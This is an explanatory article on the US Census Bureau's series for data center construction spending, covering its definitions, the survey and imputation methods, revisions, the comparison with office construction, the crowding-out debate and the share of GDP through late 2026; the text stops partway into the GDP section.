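# US Census Bureau data on data center construction spending

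## What the Census Bureau counts as data center construction

The US Census Bureau publishes a monthly estimate of construction work on privately owned data centers, the buildings that house the servers behind cloud services, streaming and AI. The series starts in January 2014. The latest estimate, published on December 1, 2026, put October's work at a seasonally adjusted annual rate of $105.2 billion, the first reading above $100 billion, as Peck reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026). Analysts use the series to gauge the AI buildout, often by comparing it with spending on office buildings.

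The $105.2 billion is an annual rate, far more than the value of the work done in October. To calculate it, the Bureau estimates the month's work, removes the normal seasonal swings (crews get more done in summer than in January) and multiplies the result by 12. Dividing by 12 gives about $8.8 billion for the month, but that figure is still seasonally adjusted, and the unadjusted amount can differ noticeably. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), for example, private office construction has an annual rate of $145.6 billion, or $12.1 billion a month, while the unadjusted estimate for September is $12.8 billion.

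When spending is rising, an annual rate also overstates the past year's total. October was the eleventh monthly increase in a row, so spending over the twelve months ending in October was well under $105.2 billion. The Bureau does not adjust these figures for inflation, but some charts do. Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026) shows single months in 2021 dollars, without seasonal adjustment, so its values are far below the headline numbers.

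### Work done, month by month

The Bureau estimates value put in place, which is the value of construction work done at a site in a given period, regardless of when the project began or when the owner pays.

Suppose a company announces a $600 million data center in January, breaks ground in June and finishes two years later. The project adds nothing to the series until June, and then adds the value of the work done each month. If the work proceeded evenly, that would be $25 million a month, or $300 million at an annual rate, though work on real projects is less even. A tally of announcements would include the full $600 million from January, even if the company dropped the plan in March.

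The Census Bureau counts spending on private data centers when the work is done, regardless of when the owner pays for it. Owners report their costs in a monthly survey, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Progress Reporting Survey*. On the 2018 version of the form, they enter costs in the month of the work and include retainage, the part of each bill that an owner holds back until the job is complete. For some other kinds of construction, the Bureau uses payments instead, or spreads a project's total cost over a standard pattern of progress.

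### What goes in and what stays out

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Definitions of Construction* lists the costs that make up value put in place on a single project:

- Materials, once workers have installed or erected them. By this rule a transformer on order, or sitting in a warehouse, counts for nothing yet.
- Labor, whether the workers belong to a contractor or to the owner, along with a share of the rent on construction equipment.
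- The contractor's profit.
- Architectural and engineering work.
- Overhead and office costs that the owner charges to the project.
- Interest and taxes that the owner pays during construction.

The estimate includes some items that most people wouldn't think of as building, such as interest on construction loans, so higher borrowing costs can in principle raise it without any additional building. Owners give the Bureau a total for design, overhead and interest rather than monthly figures, and the Bureau scales up the monthly construction reports to allow for these items.

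The Census Bureau counts spending on new buildings, additions, conversions and major replacements, such as a complete new heating system. The series therefore includes the cost of gutting and refitting an old data center. It also includes site preparation, parking lots, outdoor lighting and utility connections, along with the mechanical and electrical systems that serve the building: plumbing, electrical work, elevators, central air-conditioning and emergency backup power.

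The Bureau leaves out land, maintenance and repairs. It also leaves out equipment that fits a building for its particular use. Its examples include church pews, hospital X-ray machines, and racks and servers in data centers. The spending figures therefore exclude the computers, which are the largest part of an AI data center's cost.

### More than a shell

The official definition includes power and cooling systems, but press accounts often describe the series more narrowly. Axios, covering the July 2026 figures, wrote that the series includes only the cost of the warehouse-like structures "often referred to as shells". Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* says the data account for "only structural construction". Both are right that the series excludes servers. But a shell usually means the frame, roof and walls, and the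 power and cooling systems cost several times as much.

*Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, gives average shares for US projects. It separates air-cooled data centers from the denser, liquid-cooled ones meant for AI.

| Share of construction cost | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| General contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | 10% |
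| Shell and architectural work | 14% | 9% |
| Mechanical systems, including equipment | 22% | 33% |
| Electrical systems, including equipment | 54% | 48% |

Mechanical and electrical systems thus make up 76 percent of the cost of an air-cooled building and 81 percent of the cost of a liquid-cooled one. According to Turner & Townsend's *Methodology*, these costs omit site works and professional fees. The Census Bureau counts both, so the two measures match only loosely. Adding those items would make the shell's share even smaller.

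Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers, estimates in its *Methodology* that a data center's capital cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and the facility, land and utility works account for $12 billion. Applying the consultancy's liquid-cooled shares to the $12 billion gives about $1.1 billion for the shell and $9.7 billion for mechanical and electrical systems. Both figures are slightly too high, because the $12 billion includes land and substations, which those shares do not cover. The shell is therefore roughly 3 percent of the total capital cost. The Axios article that mentions shells cites estimates that construction is about 20 percent of the all-in cost of a data center, which is far more than a bare building could account for.

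The definition therefore covers more than the building shell, but the estimate may not include all spending on power and cooling equipment. The definition lists emergency backup power as construction, yet the instructions on the 2018 survey form exclude generators as production machinery, along with compressors, motors and computer systems. An owner following the form in good faith could report backup generators under "other capital expenditures", which the Bureau does not count.

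Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein of about $35 billion per gigawatt. Mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of that, and generators and turbines for about 6 percent, or some $2 billion. If owners left out all of their generators, the series would miss nearly a fifth of the mechanical and electrical spending, but it would still cover much more than building shells.

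Equipment that the owner buys directly raises a similar problem. The form has a line for construction materials that the owner supplies, and a chiller bolted into the cooling system seems to belong there. But the form also has a line for machinery and equipment, which the estimate excludes. Whether the chiller is counted depends largely on which line the person filling in the form thinks fits best.

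### Where the category ends

The Bureau defines a data center as a building with "the hardware needed for storing, processing, and transmitting digital information". This definition covers buildings full of AI chips as well as those that store family photos or stream films, and the Bureau does not separate them. Treating the whole series as AI spending therefore overstates AI's share, and the series cannot be used to work out by how much.

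The Census Bureau counts only private projects as data center construction, and a project is private if its owner during construction is private. A data center that a developer builds and then leases to a federal agency is therefore included, while one that the agency builds itself goes into public construction. The omitted spending cannot be large, since all public office construction ran at an annual rate of only $16.7 billion in September 2026.

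The Bureau's description of general offices still includes "computer centers." This may be left over from the years before data centers had their own category, but the Bureau gives no rule for telling a computer center from a data center. Any data center counted as a general office makes the data center series too low and the general office series too high, and both errors distort the usual comparison between the two.

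Electric power is the largest spending category that borders on data center construction. The Bureau's power category covers power plants, substations, transformers and transmission lines, including a substation or line that a utility builds to serve a new data center. Private power construction ran at an annual rate of $171.7 billion in September 2026. Some of that spending must be part of the AI buildout, but the Bureau divides the category into electricity, gas and oil, not by customer.

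The definitions do not settle how to classify power plants and substations on the data center's own land. These are fairly common. Epoch AI treats a nearby substation as one of the features that identify an AI data center from the air, and its satellite images of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas show gas turbines next to the buildings. The Bureau lists power plants under power, and a turbine that runs the site every day is hardly *emergency* backup power. But the survey form counts "fixed, auxiliary structures" that the owner builds within the property lines as part of the project. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Latest News*, the Bureau has classified private nonresidential projects by end use instead of building type since 1993. That rule could support either classification, since the turbines produce electricity but the data center uses it for computing.

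Whether an on-site power plant counts as data center construction probably depends on how the project is listed. According to its *Construction Spending* methodology, the U.S. Census Bureau gives each project a single code for its type of construction and surveys power projects by unregulated owners in the same way as other private buildings. A gas plant that enters the Bureau's source list as a separate project would presumably get a power code, while the same plant included in the contract for a data center campus would be counted with the data center. If so, two identical sites could add quite different amounts to the data center series. Epoch AI's cost model is little help in estimating the difference, because it assumes a site draws all its power from the grid and leaves out on-site generation.

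### How the series came to be published

Until mid-2024, the Bureau did not publish data center spending separately. It included that spending in the private office category, whose other two parts are general offices and financial offices such as banks. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association for construction firms, and others had asked for a separate figure for years. The Bureau posted one on July 1, 2024, along with its figures for May. According to Metal Construction News, the monthly estimates went back to 2014.

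The new figures showed that growth in data center construction had masked a decline in other office construction. In the Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Slips 0.1 Percent In May* (2024), the association's chief economist, Ken Simonson, noted that private office spending had fallen just 1.7 percent in twelve months, although data center spending had risen 69 percent and spending on all other private offices had fallen 18.5 percent. In an article for NAIOP, an association of commercial real estate developers, Simonson put data centers at $27 billion of an $82 billion annual rate of office spending. These figures imply that data center spending rose by about $11 billion and other office spending fell by about $12 billion.

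The monthly release still has only one line for private offices, and in 2026 it misleads in the opposite direction, by suggesting a boom in office building. Data centers now account for more than two-thirds of the category, according to Peck. The line was 39.5 percent higher in September than a year earlier, but spending on traditional offices fell 1 percent in October, to an annual rate of $45.9 billion.

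To see the parts of the private office total, a reader has to open the monthly private construction files on the U.S. Census Bureau's *Historical Value Put in Place* page. The files come in seasonally adjusted and unadjusted versions and list general offices on their own line. Subtracting data centers from the private office total, as Simonson did, gives a slightly different comparison than using that line, because the remainder also includes banks.

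## What the monthly figures show

Spending on data center construction rose from an annual rate of $1.64 billion in January 2014 to $105.2 billion in October 2026, a 64-fold increase. Most of the increase came after 2022, and more than a third of the full increase came between May and October 2026.

| Month | Annual rate | Average growth per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | $1.64 billion | |
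| February 2020 | about $9 billion | about 32% |
| November 2022 | about $14 billion | about 17% |
| May 2025 | about $48 billion | about 65% |
| October 2025 | $54.3 billion | about 33% |
| May 2026 | about $66 billion | about 41% |
| October 2026 | $105.2 billion | about 200% |

The first and last figures come from Peck, and the 93.9 percent rise that Peck reports for the latest year gives the one for October 2025. The others are estimates that follow from published shares and growth rates:

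- February 2020: Data centers made up 11 percent of the private office category before the pandemic, according to Peck, when general offices were at about $73 billion.
- November 2022: KPMG's *Construction spending lags overall* (2026) puts growth up to May 2026 at 328 percent since "the first frontier large language model hit the market", presumably a reference to ChatGPT.
- May 2025: AGC's *Building More Than Data*, a web page by the Associated General Contractors, puts May 2026 at $59.3 billion, 23 percent above a year earlier.
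- May 2026: Obando (2026), in *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*, cites annualized growth of 217 percent since May. Working back from September's rate of about $97 billion gives $66 billion. AGC's figure is lower because the Census Bureau has since revised May upward.

Older versions of the data give figures for some of the years in between. Richter's *Construction of Data Centers, Power Plants, Factories, and Office Buildings* put spending in January 2026 at $47 billion, up 31 percent in a year and 409 percent since the start of 2021. Those increases imply about $9 billion in early 2021 and $36 billion in January 2025, though the second figure is probably too low, since the Bureau has raised its estimates for recent months. Simonson's figure for May 2024 was $27 billion. So spending on data center construction barely grew in 2020, was between $9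 billion and $14 billion in early 2022, and roughly doubled between late 2022 and the spring of 2024.

Spending began to rise faster at about the time ChatGPT came out. Ordinary demand for cloud services, rather than AI, must account for some of the early growth, because companies had planned the buildings that were going up in early 2023 before ChatGPT existed.

### The five months to October 2026

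Growth slowed in 2025. Spending ran at an annual rate of about $48 billion in May and $49.05 billion in August, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026). Growth sped up in 2026. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, pointed out that spending rose by at least 8 percent every month from June to October. Growth of 8 percent a month would multiply spending by 2.5 in a year.

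EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) puts the increase in the annual rate of spending since the start of 2026 at $49.7 billion. About $39 billion of that came after May. In five months, the rate rose by nearly three times its November 2022 level.

The same article ranks October's year-over-year gain as the third largest since 2014. The ranking must be by percentage, because no earlier twelve-month gain reached October's $51 billion. The two larger percentage gains probably came in the first years of the series, when a few big projects could double the total.

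Year-over-year growth jumped from 23 percent in May, as first published, to 94 percent in October. Some of that jump reflects a slow period in 2025, which left a low base for comparison. Poleg warns about such base effects and about revisions in *The Data Center Construction Pulse*. But the monthly increases, which don't depend on the year-earlier figures, are very large.

### Data centers and offices

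Construction spending on general offices peaked at an annual rate of $72.9 billion in February 2020, the month before office staff were sent home because of the pandemic. By October 2026 it had fallen 37 percent, to $45.9 billion. Data center spending passed general office spending in April 2025, according to current figures (December 2025 in earlier versions of the data), and is now 2.3 times as high.

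Spending on data centers overtook spending on offices both because it rose and because office spending fell. In February 2020, office spending was about $64 billion higher. By April 2025, data center spending had risen by about $39 billion and office spending had fallen by about $25 billion, leaving both at roughly $48 billion. The growth in data center spending therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap.

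Spending on data centers would have overtaken spending on offices even if office spending had not fallen. Phillips (2026), in *Data center construction spending surged in July*, reports a rate of more than $75 billion for July 2026, which is above the office peak. Because office spending fell, data centers overtook offices about 15 months earlier, in April 2025. The gap has widened since then almost entirely because data center spending has risen by about $57 billion, while office spending has fallen by only about $2 billion more.

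The comparison between data center and office spending is a fair guide to where builders' work has moved, since the Bureau measures both in the same way. It is poor evidence that AI is replacing office workers. Office construction began to fall in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and developers also have to consider vacancies, remote work and interest rates.

The comparison also doesn't show how much computing capacity builders have added. Poleg notes in *Data Centers Are Eating the Office Category* that spending is a flow, which is different from completed floor area or operating capacity. Most of the money in a data center goes into power and cooling systems, so $1 billion of data center work produces much less floor space than $1 billion of office work. Spending can also rise without adding capacity if electricians and transformers cost more.

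The combined private office line in the monthly release does not show data center spending overtaking spending on other private offices. That line rose by $41 billion in the year to September 2026. Data center spending rose by more than that, from between $49 billion and $54 billion (the August and October readings for 2025) to about $97 billion, so spending on all other private offices must have fallen by a few billion dollars.

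### Data centers and other construction

Data centers accounted for 8.0 percent of private nonresidential construction spending in May 2026, according to AGC, or nearly 9 percent after revisions. By October their share was about 13 percent, an estimate based on $105.2 billion in data center spending and a private nonresidential total of roughly $798 billion. That total is September's figure plus the 1 percent increase that Obando (2026) reports in *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*. If the Bureau made data centers a main category, they would rank fourth, behind power, manufacturing and commercial buildings such as stores and warehouses.

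Data center construction spending in October equaled about 4.8 percent of September's total for all US construction, including housing and public works. In July, Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) forecast a share of 4.5 percent for 2030. If both calculations use the same kind of total, data centers passed the forecast share four years early.

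The rest of private construction has mostly shrunk. The table uses the U.S. Census Bureau's September release. The figure for home improvements is private residential spending minus spending on new houses and apartments.

| Private construction, annual rate | September 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices, including data centers | $104.4 billion | $145.6 billion | +$41.3 billion |
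| Power | $153.1 billion | $171.7 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Manufacturing | $203.7 billion | $167.2 billion | −$36.5 billion |
| Other nonresidential | $311.9 billion | $306.0 billion | −$5.9 billion |
| New housing | $529.3 billion | $519.3 billion | −$10.0 billion |
| Home improvements | $401.9 billion | $329.5 billion | −$72.4 billion |
| Total | $1,704.4 billion | $1,639.3 billion | −$65.0 billion |

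Spending on factories fell 17.9 percent over the year, while spending on power projects rose 12.1 percent. By these figures, private power construction overtook factory construction in August 2026, though only some of that power work serves data centers.

Data centers and power also helped return private nonresidential spending to year-over-year growth. In May, it was 6.6 percent lower than a year earlier, according to KPMG, and nonresidential spending without data centers and power was down 11.3 percent. By September, the private total was 2.3 percent higher than a year earlier. It rose by $41 billion between May and September. Offices and power together rose by $43 billion, while all other private nonresidential spending combined fell slightly.

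### The dispute over crowding out

While data center construction boomed, other private construction fell by about $88 billion, or 5.3 percent, in the year to August 2026, EconoTimes calculated. Economists disagree about whether data centers caused any of that decline. An investment boom can crowd out other building by taking workers and materials that other projects need, or by raising borrowing costs.

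There is good evidence that data centers compete for workers. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle found that gross margins on data center construction are more than twice those on non-tech projects, which draws resources away from other work. Oxford Economics cites reports that workers with specialized skills can double their wages by moving to data center projects. It also found that building costs had risen more than 7 percent in a year in markets such as Dallas, Baltimore and Pittsburgh, compared with a national average of 3.9 percent.

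That is evidence of local shortages, but construction costs have also risen for other reasons. KPMG reported that input prices rose 8.1 percent in the year to May 2026. Diesel led the increase after war broke out in the Middle East, and tariffs raised the prices of aluminum, copper and steel.

The argument about borrowing is broader. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*, reported that Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research was already warning of crowding out in August 2025. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) explains how it would work. When the economy is near full employment, there is little idle credit, so companies that want to borrow heavily for AI bid up interest rates. Higher rates discourage investment in houses, offices and factories, which last for decades, more than investment in AI chips, which lose their value quickly.

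Krugman also compares the AI boom with the technology boom of the 1990s, when investment outside technology rose. He thinks the main difference is that large inflows of foreign capital helped pay for the earlier boom, while balance of payments data show no sign of a similar surge now.

Goldman's economists estimate that the surge in AI-related debt has raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage point and reduced other investment by perhaps $10 billion. Krugman, however, calls the AI boom the main cause of the rise in long-term interest rates. Goldman's estimate covers the effect of AI debt on companies' borrowing costs, while Krugman's claim is about long-term rates in general, so the two don't quite contradict each other. But blaming AI for a large share of the lost construction requires an effect closer to the one Krugman describes.

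Others give causes other than data centers for the decline. In NRCA's *Construction spending was unchanged in October 2025* (2026), Basu attributes much of it to a "precipitous drop in manufacturing investment" as factory projects that the CHIPS Act made possible wind down. The act, passed in 2022, subsidizes chip factories in the United States. For housing, KPMG points to high mortgage rates and a glut of new apartments that pushed rents down. The economist Alex Tabarrok, replying to Krugman, cites tariffs, uncertainty and fading subsidies, and argues that comparing construction totals cannot show what investment would have been without the boom.

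Basu's explanation fits the nonresidential figures well. Private nonresidential construction other than offices and power fell by $42 billion in the year to September, and factories account for 86 percent of that. The subsidized boom in factory building was likely to fade as its projects finished, with or without AI. The decline in general office construction also has an earlier cause, since it began when data center construction was only about $9 billion a year.

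Home improvements show the largest decline in the table, but they are weak evidence for either side. The estimate fell by $49 billion between August and September, after rising by $31 billion the month before. Neither interest rates nor a shortage of electricians would plausibly cause swings that large. The swings also make the total unreliable. Private construction outside data centers fell by about $88 billion in the year to August, but by roughly $110 billion in the year to September.

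Between May and September 2026, the annual rate of spending on data center construction rose by about $31 billion, while private nonresidential construction outside offices and power fell by only $2 billion, or 0.5 percent. That small decline counts against a strong and immediate effect on labor and materials, because other work should have fallen sharply if data centers were quickly taking crews from other sites.

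Data center construction could still be crowding out other projects, but more slowly. When electricians become expensive, owners are more likely to postpone their next hospital than to abandon a half-finished one. Value put in place would then fall a year or two later, when the postponed work would have been under way. Simonson said after the October release that other projects were "being held back", which fits either explanation.

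High interest rates also fit both explanations. If a homebuilder cancels a project because of high rates, the AI boom caused the cancellation only if Krugman is right about why rates rose. The construction totals are the same either way. To settle the question, economists would need an estimate of what rates would have been without AI borrowing and records of canceled and delayed projects, ideally comparing places that have many data centers with similar places that have few.

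## How the survey produces the estimate and how far it can err

The monthly survey behind the data center estimate has little sampling error, because the Census Bureau includes every listed project worth $100 million or more. Missing answers are a much bigger problem. In 2025, owners' reports covered less than a quarter of private nonresidential construction by value. Revisions are also large, and in 2026 they raised some data center figures by about a fifth.

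### One project's path through the survey

The imaginary $600 million data center, which takes two years to build, first appears on the Dodge list, Dodge Data & Analytics' commercial list of construction projects. The U.S. Census Bureau draws its sample from this list and adds a few projects from areas that don't require building permits. According to the Bureau's current methodology, about 7,400 private projects worth at least $75,000 become eligible each month, and the Bureau picks about 690 of them.

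The chance of selection rises with a project's listed value. These are the rates for private offices, including data centers:

| Listed value | Chance of selection | Projects each one represents |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | Certain | 1 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| $5 million to $10 million | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| $750,000 to $5 million | 1 in 8 | 8 |
| $250,000 to $750,000 | 1 in 33 | 33 |
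| $75,000 to $250,000 | 1 in 53 | 53 |

The $600 million project is therefore certain to enter the sample. Until January 2023, any project worth $10 million or more was also certain to enter. The Bureau raised the threshold to reduce its workload, according to the Census Bureau's *Construction Progress Reporting Surveys*, a 2024 filing to the White House budget office.

A project stays in the sample until it is finished. The Bureau first asks the owner for the start date and the total construction cost, and then asks every month for the value of the work done. Answering is voluntary. The Bureau has about three weeks after the end of each month to collect answers, and it follows up on late ones with emails, letters and calls. If it can't reach an owner for three months, it stops expecting reports on the project and fills in the later monthly values itself.

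To get a national figure, the Bureau multiplies each project's monthly value by a weight and adds up the results. The weight starts as the number of projects the sampled one represents, which is 1 for the $600 million data center. The Bureau then adjusts the weight for design and overhead costs, duplicate listings, and unusually large projects that entered the sample by chance. Finally, the Bureau adds 25 percent to private nonresidential construction for projects missing from the Dodge list.

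### Why sampling error is small

Sampling error arises because the U.S. Census Bureau surveys only some of the projects on its list. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error as a percentage of the estimate. It is 1.0 percent for the private office category in the Bureau's September 2026 release. That gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about 1.6 percent either way, or $2.4 billion on an annual rate of $145.6 billion. The release has no separate figure for data centers.

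The measured error is only 1.0 percent because the survey samples every project worth $100 million or more, so none of them can be left out by chance. The Bureau's variance formula weights each group of projects in proportion to one minus its sampling rate. For these large projects the rate is one, so they add nothing to the measured error, even if none of their owners report. The 1.0 percent therefore leaves out most of the possible error in an estimate of very large data centers.

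The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026) gives a coefficient of variation of 1.5 percent for private offices. The coefficient probably fell because a larger share of spending now goes to sites that are certain to be in the sample. This makes the estimate look more precise, but it doesn't mean that more owners are reporting.

### Owners who do not report

In 2023, 25 percent of private nonresidential projects in the sample reported their monthly work, according to an older version of the U.S. Census Bureau's methodology. By 2025 the response rate had fallen to 17.9 percent, and the imputation rate, which is the share of value that the Bureau had to fill in, had risen from 68 percent to 77.8 percent. The Bureau gives neither rate for data centers. If the 2025 imputation rate applied to them, about $82 billion of the $105.2 billion estimate for October would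 be imputed.

Most of the missing reports are due to refusals. The 2024 filing shows that in the year to April 2024, owners reported within three months on 24 percent of the private nonresidential projects in the sample, but on 65 percent when projects whose owners had refused are excluded. Those rates imply that the owners of more than 60 percent of the projects had refused. Some had refused on an earlier project, and the Bureau no longer sends them the monthly survey. Refusals could matter a great deal for data centers because a few companies own many of the largest sites, so a single company's refusal could remove reports on billions of dollars of work.

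Imputation still uses some information from owners who don't report monthly, because many of them give the Bureau a total cost. In the same year, reports of total cost covered 56 percent of private nonresidential value, while reports of monthly work covered 29 percent. When the Bureau knows a project's total cost and start date, it fills in a missing month as follows:

*Imputed work = the project's total cost × (work done that month on comparable reporting projects ÷ the total cost of those projects)*

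The Bureau treats projects as comparable if they started about the same number of months earlier and are in the same one of seven cost groups. It ignores the type of building at this step, so the pace of work on hospitals and factories can help determine the figure for a data center. It also sets a minimum of 1 percent of total cost per month.

In an invented example, a $600 million data center is in its tenth month, and its owner doesn't report. Comparable projects that did report have a combined cost of $5 billion and completed $250 million of work during the month, or 5 percent of that cost. The Bureau therefore enters 5 percent of $600 million, or $30 million, for the data center. If the work is proceeding evenly over two years, the true figure is $25 million.

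A month later, the Bureau receives a late report on another comparable project, which cost $1 billion and had $80 million of work completed. This raises the share to 5.5 percent ($330 million of $6 billion) and the data center's figure to $33 million, although the Bureau has learned nothing new about the data center itself. The Bureau recalculates missing values in this way for the past 24 months.

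If data centers go up faster than other projects of similar size, the rule spreads their cost over too many months. The estimates would then be too low during a boom and too high later. The rule could also hide the start of a downturn. If a nonreporting owner stops work, the Bureau would keep adding work at the pace of comparable active projects until it learned of the halt or the imputed work reached the project's total cost. Both points are inferences from the rule, and the Bureau has not published estimates of either effect.

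The Bureau studied whether missing answers bias its estimates, using reports from March 2015 to May 2017. Owners of projects that were certain to be in the sample responded more often than others, but their answers covered a smaller share of value. The share of value covered was also lower for projects worth $10 million or more and for factories. The Bureau then checked for bias in listed project values, which it has for both respondents and nonrespondents. The bias was largest among smaller projects and in power, health care and religious construction. It pointed toward overestimates in most categories but an underestimate for factories.

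These results are weak evidence about today's data centers. They predate most of the boom, and they compare listed values, whereas the accuracy of imputation depends mainly on whether nonrespondents build at the same pace as respondents. For factories, the Bureau also periodically checks the monthly estimates against its Annual Capital Expenditures Survey and adjusts them to match. The methodology describes no such adjustment for private offices or data centers.

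### The 25 percent addition

The Bureau based the 25 percent addition on a comparison between the Dodge list and a sample of projects that had received building permits. Without the addition, October's $105.2 billion would be about $84 billion.

This percentage probably doesn't suit giant data centers. A commercial list can easily miss a small office renovation, but it is less likely to miss a billion-dollar campus, which needs permits, power and usually a public announcement. If the Dodge list missed only 5 percent of data center work, for example, the October figure would be about $88 billion. This is an inference, since the Bureau doesn't separately estimate missing data centers. The list could still miss later phases of a campus or include them late.

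The Bureau's treatment of state and local construction gives some reason to doubt that one factor suits every type of private nonresidential project. It multiplies state and local school construction by 1.20 and power construction by 5.85, but uses 1.25 for all private nonresidential types. The Bureau also warns in its methodology that the addition for missing projects is based on a fixed period, doesn't reflect later changes in their share, and may itself introduce bias. In 2019, the Bureau had to adjust its estimates after it identified more projects that belonged on its list.

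Adding a constant 25 percent doesn't affect growth rates, or the ratio of data center spending to general office spending, since both get the same addition. But if the list misses many small office projects and few data centers, the published ratio of 2.3 is too high.

### Servers in listed values

Servers could raise the estimate even though the U.S. Census Bureau excludes them from construction. When an owner doesn't give a total cost, the Bureau imputes one by multiplying the project's listed value by the ratio of reported costs to listed values among similar projects completed in the past year. If the listed value of a data center includes the planned computers, the imputed construction cost could be much too high.

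A listing that included servers and networking would be about three times the cost of the facility, since they make up about two-thirds of a data center's capital cost in Epoch AI's breakdown. The Bureau's ratio would correct this only if the completed projects used to calculate it had similarly inflated listings. But the Bureau calculates the ratio for five broad groups of construction types, divided by size, so ordinary buildings probably influence the result.

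This is also an inference, because the methodology doesn't specify whether listed values for data centers include servers. If an owner reports the construction cost correctly, the problem doesn't affect that project. Comparing listed values with reported costs for data centers alone would settle the question.

### How much the figures change

With each monthly release, the Bureau revises the figures for the two previous months. It also makes an annual revision that goes back several years, published with the May figures around July 1. In 2026, the annual revision changed the unadjusted figures back to January 2024 and the seasonally adjusted ones back to January 2019, according to *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026), an article by ACEC, a trade association for engineering firms.

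| Annual rate | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers, April 2025 | about $39.5 billion | about $48 billion | about +21% |
| Private offices, September 2025 | $90.0 billion | $104.4 billion | +16% |
| Data centers, January 2026 | $46.9 billion | about $55.5 billion | about +18% |
| Data centers, May 2026 | $59.3 billion | about $66 billion | about +11% |

The private office figures come directly from two Census releases. The latest January figure is derived from EconoTimes' report that spending rose by $49.7 billion between the start of 2026 and October. The April 2025 figure is derived from Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026), which put April 2026 spending at $50.7 billion, about 28 percent above a year earlier.

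These revisions are far larger than the sampling error. The September 2025 estimate for private offices was revised by $14.4 billion, while a coefficient of 1.5 percent would have given a confidence interval of about $2.2 billion either way.

The annual revision also changed the month in which data center spending overtook general office spending, from December 2025 to April 2025. Building Design+Construction had given the December date in March 2026. Before the revision, the April 2025 figure for data centers was too low to overtake offices that month.

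Comparing figures from before and after the revision can also show growth that did not happen. The Bureau's first estimate for April 2026 was $50.7 billion. Its first estimate for May, published after the annual revision, was $59.3 billion, or 17 percent higher. If the revision raised the April 2026 figure by the same percentage as the April 2025 figure, it accounts for the whole difference.

Revisions also change monthly growth rates. Initial estimates showed data center spending rising 7 percent in June 2026, according to Construction Executive's *June Nonresidential Construction Spending Up on Strength of Data Centers* (2026), and 6.2 percent in July, according to the National Association of Home Builders (2026). The revised estimates show gains of at least 8 percent in both months.

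All of these data center revisions were upward, but future ones may not be. The estimate for private factory construction in September 2025 fell from $214.3 billion to $203.7 billion between the same two releases in which the office figure rose.

### Delays from the 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down for 43 days in the fall of 2025, which delayed construction figures for months. The October 2025 estimates came out on January 21, 2026, according to KPMG's *Construction spending rebounded in October* (2026). The Bureau published the November and December estimates together on February 27 and moved the January release from March 2 to March 23.

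Dodge published its own estimates of the missing totals. GlobeSt's *Dodge fills construction data void with census style estimates* (2025) reported Dodge's estimate of total construction spending in October 2025 as $2,187.6 billion, about 0.9 percent above the $2,167.9 billion in the Bureau's February release. Construction Owners' *U.S. Construction Spending Remains Stable in February 2026 Despite Federal Data Delays* (2026) describes a similar Dodge estimate for February 2026, when official figures were still late.

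The delay also makes some first estimates hard to compare. The first figure for November 2025 already included late reports and corrections that would normally arrive with the first revision, so it is better to treat that month separately when measuring how much first estimates are usually revised.

### Reading a new monthly figure

A few habits prevent most mistakes with a new release:

- **Use one version of the data.** Download the whole series again each month, and calculate growth from that file. Old news articles are useful for measuring revisions, but not for measuring growth.
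- **Look at several months together.** The U.S. Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment measures show that data center spending moves by an average of 5.6 percent a month, up or down, compared with 2.6 percent for general offices. A single 5 percent change may therefore be noise. The Bureau warns that a trend in a specific category can take as long as eight months to establish. Data center spending has now risen for eleven.
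- **Allow for changes of 10 percent or more in recent levels.** The published sampling error is a poor guide to how far a figure may move, especially before an annual revision. The next one should arrive around July 1, 2027.
- **Be careful with milestones.** With September at about $97 billion, an upward revision of 3 percent or so would make it the first month above $100 billion instead of October.
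- **Check a downturn against other evidence.** Permits, company reports and satellite images can show whether work has stopped at large sites whose owners don't answer the survey.

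## What the series says about the weight of data centers in the economy

Data center construction equaled about 0.32 percent of US GDP in October 2026, and its growth over the previous year contributed about 0.16 percentage points to GDP growth, not adjusted for inflation. With servers and other computing equipment included, the share is probably closer to 1 percent, but the effect on growth is harder to estimate because US companies import most of that equipment.

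### Share of GDP and contribution to growth

The share is October's $105.2 billion divided by an estimated GDP of about $33 trillion. The estimate starts from the third quarter of 2025, when GDP ran at $31.1 trillion a year, according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions (GDPSOPQ027S)* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database. It assumes that GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of about 5 percent in the next two quarters. For the two quarters after that, it uses rates from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP. Growth was 8.0 percent in the second quarter of 2026, by an early estimate in BEA (2026), and 6.2 percent in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

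A share of GDP measures how large an activity is. A contribution to growth measures how much the activity's expansion adds to the growth of the whole economy:

*Contribution to growth = share of GDP in the earlier period × the activity's growth since then*

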